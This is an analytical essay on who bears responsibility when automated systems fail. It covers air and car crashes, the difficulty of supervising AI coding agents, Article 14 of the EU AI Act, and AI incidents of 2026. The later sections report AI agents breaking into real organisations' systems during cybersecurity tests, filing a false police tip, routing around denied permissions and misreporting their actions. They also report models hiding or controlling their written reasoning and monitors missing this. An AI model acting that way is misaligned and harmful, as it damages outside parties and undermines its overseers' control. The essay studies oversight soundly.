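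Claims Journal reported that the court found the companies "solely culpable". The published findings are narrower. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash, but did not deny that the pilots made mistakes. The president of the victims' association nevertheless said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The French pilots' union, SNPL, also welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

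Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that the conviction contradicted the position prosecutors had taken at the first trial. A lawyer for the families said the evidence could be heard a third time if the court found fault with the ruling. The press had reported no decision by early December 2026.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

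The Williston crash never led to a jury verdict on Autopilot's design, but a later crash in the same state did. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

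In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' two main criticisms of the design were that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. The NTSB had made the same criticisms after Williston. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the ruling that allowed a jury to consider both.

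Tesla argued after the trial that McGee alone caused the injuries. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), business groups opposing the verdict argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They also object that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard at the time: limits on where Autopilot could be used, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They warn that manufacturers might respond by offering fewer safety features.

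The argument about hindsight works best for the braking, which could also have made cars stop for hazards that were not there. It is much less convincing for the other two, since the NTSB had pointed out in 2017 that Tesla's map data could identify unsuitable roads, and Cadillac was selling a car with a driver-monitoring camera by 2018. The accelerator is a more serious difficulty for the plaintiffs. Their case depends on the claim that McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot, which no recording from the car can settle.

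Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict. If the court upholds it, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending after the July 2026 briefs.

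This appears to be the only jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash since the start of 2025, partly because Tesla has settled other cases. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports one settlement over a death in 2023, and *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports another over a crash into a parked fire truck the same year. Settlements compensate families without any finding about the design.

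### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

A common objection to the systems view is that when everyone shares responsibility, no one is held responsible. The actor map of the Tempe crash had 19 actors, each of whom could blame the other 18. A manager who had ignored a warning could blame "the system" as easily as a company can blame an operator.

The objection is partly right, but it treats blame as a fixed quantity, so that blaming one person more means blaming another less. Compensation does work like that, because the victims should be paid only once, but one person's guilt does not reduce another's. If two people each leave a gate unlocked and a child wanders onto a railway line, neither is less careless because the other was careless too. The French court imposed the maximum fine on both Airbus and Air France rather than dividing one fine between them.

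Defenders of the systems view can also assign duties by role. For example, saying that the manufacturer did not warn airlines about a fault it knew of identifies a duty and who had it, which saying "the system failed" does not. This is easier if an organisation assigned the duty before the accident. Uber had no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash, so nobody there had the specific job of asking what would happen during the one-second pause. An organisation should not escape responsibility by leaving such a job unfilled, which is a good reason to hold the company or its senior managers responsible for the gap.

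Critics still have a point that naming a company's duty does little if breaching it costs almost nothing. Insurance Journal describes the French fines as equal to a few minutes of either company's revenue. Uber's operator is the only individual convicted across the Air France and Tempe cases, and she was sentenced more than five years after the Tempe crash.

Explaining what an operator did does not necessarily excuse it. Boredom explains why people who monitor automation look away, but they may still have been able to keep watching. A useful test of blame is whether a competent and conscientious person in the same position might well have done the same. Many pilots might have missed the vibration gauge at Kegworth, so the explanation there removes much of the blame. Explanation removes less of the blame when an operator streams a television show at the wheel, because far fewer operators would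 have done that.

### Punishment and incident reporting

Even deserved punishment can do harm if it makes people hide their mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from air traffic control. After Dutch prosecutors took controllers to court over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, incident reports from Dutch controllers reportedly fell by about half. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that kept reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. The Danish air traffic control provider received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

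A change that large is hard to explain without the new law, but it does not isolate the effect of punishment, because the Danish law also made reporting compulsory and penalised failure to report. The Dutch figure comes from one organisation after one prosecution. More reports gave managers more to learn from, but they do not prove that flying became safer.

Airlines also have to learn from what their staff report, as Air France 447 shows. Air France's captains had reported earlier losses of airspeed readings, and the appeal court convicted the airline partly for how it handled those reports. Punishing a company for ignoring reports gives managers a reason to read them and should not discourage staff from making them, whereas punishing the pilots who made the reports would have discouraged others from reporting.

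### Have courts moved towards design responsibility?

Jury verdicts on Tesla's responsibility for Autopilot crashes have shifted somewhat. In 2023 Tesla won the first US trial over a death that plaintiffs attributed to Autopilot, its second important jury victory that year (Reuters, *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash*, 2023). Two years later, a Florida jury found against the company.

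The change may be due as much to who the victims were as to the law. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' own drivers, but Benavides Leon was a bystander. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing. The manufacturer would therefore not have to pay that driver even if a jury found Autopilot defective.

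French courts have moved more clearly towards holding companies responsible than towards judging designs. Of the six faults in the Air France case, only the ECAM message was directly about how the aircraft presented information. The others concerned training, procedures, risk classification and communication. In September 2026 a Paris court also convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). Swiftair owned the aircraft but did not design it.

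American criminal law has hardly changed. Newsday reports that in 2022 prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter over a California crash that killed two people while Autopilot was on. It was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using partial automation. Who pays damages has changed more, but that change depends heavily on a Florida verdict that an appeal court could still overturn.

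## What human supervisors of AI systems need to be told

A company can name a person to supervise an AI system, and a court can later hold that person responsible for what the system did, but neither gives the person the facts or the time to prevent harm. Someone was in charge in all five accidents, but each person lacked something different, so the accidents together suggest what a supervisor needs.

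### Requirements from the accidents

| Question | Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What must the supervisor learn? | The icon at Williston showed that Autopilot was on, but not that it could miss a crossing truck. | What the automation is doing, how close it is to its limits and what it cannot handle |
| From which component? | The captain of the Vincennes heard a false altitude from his crew while the ship's computers had the right one. | The component that measured the fact or took the action, or a record the supervisor can check against it |
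| How early? | The car at Tempe alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact. | Early enough to notice, understand, decide and act |
| In what form? | The Tesla driver obeyed a message about his hands and learned nothing about the road. | A form that fits the decision the supervisor has to make |
| With what power to act? | One Air France pilot took control, and his colleague took it back without saying so. | A control that works, and that nobody can quietly undo |

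A designer has to schedule a message early enough for the supervisor to notice it, understand it, decide and act, and for the action to take effect. The total time needed was about 2.6 seconds at Tempe, but it could be many minutes for someone who has to read unfamiliar computer code.

A supervisor can get the right information and still act wrongly, as happened on Air France 447, so meeting these requirements would not guarantee a good outcome. A supervisor also should not see everything, because the important message can get lost among the others.

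### Approving the actions of an AI coding agent

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits a program's files and runs commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code is one example. In its manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to correct the delivery charges on a shop's website. The agent asks permission to run a setup script that will delete a database and build a new one. This is harmless if the database is a test copy, but if it is the live one, the shop loses its customers' orders. The programmer's decision depends on at least six exchanges.

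| Exchange | What it has to convey | How it could fail | Transaction failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer to AI agent, at the start | The task, and what to leave alone | The programmer does not mention the live database. | Incomplete |
| Database to AI agent | Whether it is the live copy | Nothing in its name or settings marks it as live. | Absent |
| AI agent to programmer, before acting | What the command will change, and whether anyone can reverse it | The prompt gives the script's name but not its effects. | Incomplete |
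| Programmer to AI agent, in reply | A refusal and the reason for it | The AI agent drops the script but deletes the data another way. | Misunderstood |
| Tests to programmer | Which behaviour they checked | The programmer takes a pass as proof that everything works. | Misunderstood |
| AI agent to programmer, afterwards | What it did | The summary states that only the charges changed. | Inappropriate |

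The example is invented, but researchers have found several of these failures in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without any prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt was a request to run a Python setup script that didn't show the code inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts for single commands, the most common kind, give the least information, while previews of file changes and summaries of plans give the most.

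*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that AI agents look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the route, but not if the user objected to the action itself. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found developers treating test results as guarantees that code was correct.

A better prompt would help the programmer, but a sandbox would protect the orders even if the programmer did not read the prompt. A sandbox limits what the AI agent's commands can reach. If the live database is outside it, no hasty approval can delete the orders. The programmer can then focus on decisions that a fixed boundary can't settle, such as whether the new charges are right.

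### How often people catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a fault that the checks missed in the remaining two. In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero.

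The participants corrected only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there were results. In 65 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often they just reran the example supplied or asked the AI agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

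A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the older finding that people stop checking reliable automation.

Detection rates ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest fault to 75 per cent for the easiest, and from 17 per cent for beginners to 57 per cent for advanced programmers, so the overall rate of 39 per cent is not a measure of how often programmers catch faults at work. The more useful finding is that people's confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had missed a fault.

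### Approval habits

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so a better measure of supervision is how many dangerous commands they stop. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports the results of an Anthropic trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and an automated check by a second model caught 89 per cent.

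If the person and the automated check missed commands independently, using both would catch about 90.5 per cent (1 − 0.864 × 0.11), hardly more than the automated check alone. A person who saw only the doubtful commands might do much better, because there would be fewer to read. Anthropic published these figures when it made the automated check the default for many users, and they support that decision. But *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) also reports that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the AI agent's plans, which makes the figures easier to believe. People apparently do exercise judgement when they get something they can judge, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because they have found an error.

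Reviewers' behaviour also appears to change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of proposed changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

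Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers also comment less when the code has fewer faults, and the study did not measure whether the AI agents' code had improved, so its figures fit either explanation.

People without a software background face similar decisions when an AI agent handles their email and shopping. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

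| How participants gave permission | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approved or refused every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the least protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Participants in all three groups still felt highly in control. Yan recruited extra people for the third group alone, so the comparison is not fully random.

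### Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate

A designer might respond to these results by showing supervisors more of what the AI agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in three studies of 12 people each, using an AI agent that browses the web. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made.

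People found errors faster with the new design, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the AI agent had approached the task reasonably. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge an explanation by whether users like it.

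Supervision helps with some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate users, for instance with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an AI agent, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the live web page, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

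### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police use. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) rather than the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

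- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

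None of these rules is in force yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. Even after the rules start, most AI coding agents will probably fall outside them, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

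Article 14 covers three of the five requirements from the accidents fairly well: what the supervisor must learn, in what form, and with what power to act. It does not specify how early the information must arrive, or that any of it must come from a source other than the supervised system. If a system alerted its supervisor clearly and accurately, but only 0.2 seconds before an accident, people presumably could not oversee it "effectively", but a regulator would have to infer a minimum warning time from that word.

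The passage on automation bias is the weakest part, because knowing about a bias does little to remove it. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants beforehand that passing the automatic checks did not guarantee correct code, but the participants still missed most of the hidden faults. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can write a warning about over-reliance, but the deployer decides whether one person reviews 20 or 200 cases a day.

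### Does the law assign blame without giving control?

Some critics think that a rule requiring human oversight can make matters worse by supplying a person to blame, the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that people may remain formally responsible for an AI agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that listing an AI agent's steps for a person to review creates "an illusion of accountability". Neither study is about the AI Act, but both criticisms would apply to a company that met Article 14 by adding an approval button.

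Another objection is that better systems are harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate automation and then catch fewer of its failures. Its criticism that Article 14 does not acknowledge this problem is too harsh. The article names over-reliance, though it does not explain how to prevent it.

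*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight: people can correct mistakes and bias, someone remains accountable when a machine cannot be, and a person can take individual circumstances into account. The article finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. The experiments weaken the third argument least. Someone refused a loan because of an unusual illness may need a human who can listen, even one who would be poor at spotting errors in a thousand routine cases.

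The text of Article 14 is a good answer to the charge that the law merely finds someone to blame. It puts the duty on the provider, not the overseer, and requires oversight to work even under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If this covers inattention, a provider could not defend a design that, like Tesla's at Williston, works only for people who never look away. But Article 14 does not settle who pays or who is prosecuted after an accident, so an overseer could still take the blame for a system that broke the rule.

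### Written reasoning as a source of information

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A supervisor or a second model can read this text and sometimes learn what the model intends to do before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers monitor written reasoning, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain useful.

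Reading a model's written reasoning is a dependable way to monitor it only if the model needs to write that reasoning down to do the task, and does not adjust the text to suit a reader. Both conditions are becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than expected.

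OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these changes to ordinary ways of improving models, so they can happen without any developer intending them. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without writing anything down. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more capable.

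An AI agent's written reasoning is still worth reading, because a stated plan to do something harmful is a good reason to stop the agent. But the absence of such a plan should not reassure a supervisor, who still needs a separate record of what the agent did.

### How AI agents differ from autopilots

An AI coding agent can wait at a prompt all night while its supervisor thinks, an advantage that the operator of a car moving at 44 miles per hour does not have. When there is a deadline, the employer has often set it and can change it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. Many of an AI agent's actions can also be undone, such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, though a sent email cannot.

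Supervision gets harder as one person is given more AI agents. A captain can fly only one aircraft at a time, but no physical limit stops a company from assigning ten agents to one employee. Suppose each agent asks for a decision every five minutes, and a careful decision takes one minute. Five agents would take up all of the employee's time. With ten, requests would arrive twice as fast as the employee could carefully decide on them, so the employee would have to approve some without reading them or let the queue grow.

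An AI agent's tasks are also less bounded. An autopilot that holds an altitude has limits its designers can list and test. An AI agent with instructions to "sort out the website" might do thousands of things, and its user may not know in advance which would be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while the AI agent was working. This makes it much harder to list everything a supervisor must learn about an AI agent than about an autopilot.

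Supervisors also need accurate reports. In the same research, a participant used the web-browsing AI agent to order food. The agent's log recorded that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. An aircraft's computers can compare readings from three pitot tubes, but asking an AI agent whether its own log is right is more like reading the same tube twice. The shop's record of the basket would have been a better check.

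In some respects, an AI agent could be closer than an autopilot to the talkative first officer that Norman wanted, because it can describe an anomaly that no designer anticipated and answer questions about it. Its account is a useful reason to look further, even if the supervisor has to confirm it elsewhere.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports one researcher's view that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. A monitoring model can read every action without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, but it is also another agent in the system. The supervisor therefore needs to know what the monitor cannot observe, and to receive its alerts in time to stop an action.

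## AI incidents of 2026 examined as failures of exchange

After a crash, an analyst can ask who had the crucial information, who needed it and what stopped it from reaching them. The same questions apply to three AI incidents of 2026: a set of cybersecurity tests, a false tip to the police and a missile strike on a school. The companies and journalists who described these incidents did not use the theory of distributed awareness, so the coding of the exchanges below is new.

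### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of text hidden on a target machine. In four of these tests, models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, knew about the connection.

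The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task.

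| Agent | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | The purpose of the test, the intended target and records of each run | The fact that the connection was open |
| Test environment | A working internet connection | Any alert to tell the testers about it |
| Claude | A false statement that it had no internet access, and output from real systems | A list of the systems it was allowed to attack |
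| Organisations attacked | The systems that the models entered | Knowledge of the attack, at least in the two cases where Anthropic first made contact |

The prompt was an inappropriate transaction because it gave the model false information, and an incomplete one because it set no limits on where the model could look. The environment's failure to alert the testers and the model's failure to get its doubts to a person were both absent transactions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but apparently nobody read this until a review of months of test records.

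That review began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found three of the incidents within a day. The fourth dated from January, and the company found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

### Blaming the model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) In September, it changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had shown "biased reasoning", by reading evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", by taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

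This looks a lot like blaming the operator. The organisation in charge gave the model false information, did not say which targets were allowed and did not watch the work as it happened, yet the new findings concern the model's reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the models had believed false information about their environment and had not decided to break out.

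Unlike accident investigators, Anthropic could gather evidence by restarting a model partway through the recorded run, changing one thing and seeing what the model did next.

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| They showed separate copies of the model each piece of output by itself. | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly did so for about 1%. |
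| They added stronger signs that the internet was real. | At one point, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about as often as before. |
| They added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. | It never published the program by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
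| They reminded it which systems were in scope. | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. |

The first two results support the judgement that the model was at fault. It had the evidence it needed, and copies of it could interpret that evidence correctly. The other two results suggest that a clear message at the right moment would usually have stopped it. Both explanations can be true, because a biased receiver can still respond to an unambiguous message.

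In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. As with the 13 Airbus crews that lost their speed readings and kept control, the same bad information led to different outcomes, so some of the explanation must lie in the component. The exact rates are less informative, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

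The case against Opus 4.7 is weaker. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the matching name made it a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. SecurityWeek reports a similar pattern in one of the incidents. In 87 per cent of its reasoning, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the approved exercise, and in 1 per cent it raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider. A prompt that named the permitted targets would have addressed this mistake.

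Independent evidence suggests that models respond to what they think a test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

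An airline that calls a pilot reckless can dismiss the pilot and keep its procedures, but Anthropic trained the model it criticised, so its finding is also a criticism of its own work. The model would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if the criticism drew attention away from the open connection. So far it has not, because Anthropic also wrote that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

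"Reckless" is therefore a fair description of what Mythos 5 did, but a poor explanation of all four incidents. The description should also be provisional, because Anthropic was investigating its own model and tests, and it admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate separately, with access to staff and records.

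### Changes to the models and the tests

Someone who sees the model as the faulty component would retrain it and test it for the same fault. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. It also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release checks.

If the incidents are read as failures of the whole system, tests need isolation, clear limits and someone watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several changes of this kind. Contractors should check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and that the exercise can be solved, because models that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere. A new automatic monitor blocks attempts to leave the test, ends the task and alerts a person.

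Anthropic also asked contractors to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is a small improvement, because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim false. The change may not be enough by itself. If a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, an instruction at the start of a run lasting 10 to 34 hours could too.

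Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. These monitors also need evidence from outside the model, such as a record of network traffic. In Anthropic's tests, the new blocking monitors did reliably catch the behaviour.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

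On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

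Most of the delay seems to have been at Anthropic. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic discovered it after 18 September and told the police within 19 days.

Anthropic had started searching its records five days after the model sent the tip, but it was looking at cybersecurity tests. By September it had widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of test. A search designed around the last incident is likely to miss other kinds, and this one could have missed a web form submission because Anthropic was then looking for incidents at least as serious as the break-ins.

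The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. This protected detectives from a false lead, but it also prevented them from noticing the problem and complaining. Forwarding all spam would be a bad remedy, since detectives would have to read through it to find one message from an AI agent. The sender was in a much better position to detect the mistake, because it could have kept a list of every form its models submitted to outside websites and had someone check it.

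Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation fits the Philadelphia case rather badly, because the model had been assigned to perform tasks on real pages and did so.

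A component-level remedy would train the model not to practise on a murder tip line, while a system-level remedy would keep practice tasks away from live websites. Anthropic took both approaches. It told reporters that it was changing its training, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also notified the government agencies involved in its other cases and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

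Cutting off the web is the more dependable of the two remedies because it works even if the training does not. However, a test on imitation websites may reveal less about how a model behaves on real ones. Cutting off the web also does nothing to shorten the delay if a model makes a similar mistake outside a test. The company needs to review what its models do in ordinary internal use to shorten that delay, and as of August it had extended its monitoring to most of that work.

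### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 children died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

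Investigators published detailed reports on Kegworth, Tempe and the other accidents, but nobody has published one on Minab. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

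Much of what the public knows comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, lists the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Newsweek adds that people ignored warnings. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) gives a similar account, but PressTV is an Iranian state outlet and Iran is a party to the war. These articles may all depend on the same few officials, so their agreement adds little evidence.

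Bloomberg reported that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

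David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision, which may well be true but does not explain the strike. If the reports are right, an inappropriate transaction came first, when old information about the site entered the targeting process as though it were current. A person who approved the target from the same information could not have seen the mistake. The ignored warnings are harder to classify. They were absent transactions if they never reached anyone who could stop the strike. If such a person understood them and went ahead anyway, the exchange worked and the decision was at fault. Only the unpublished findings could show which happened.

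The speed of the campaign matters too. Newsweek reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One team checking them all would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several teams were probably working at once, but even ten teams dividing the targets would have had less than 15 minutes for each. The staffing cuts also reportedly affected the people who protect civilians.

Someone looking for a faulty component would correct the software or discipline the person who approved the target. Someone examining the whole system would instead require every target file to show the date of its newest image, give civilian-protection staff the power to stop a strike, and limit how many targets one person can approve in a day.

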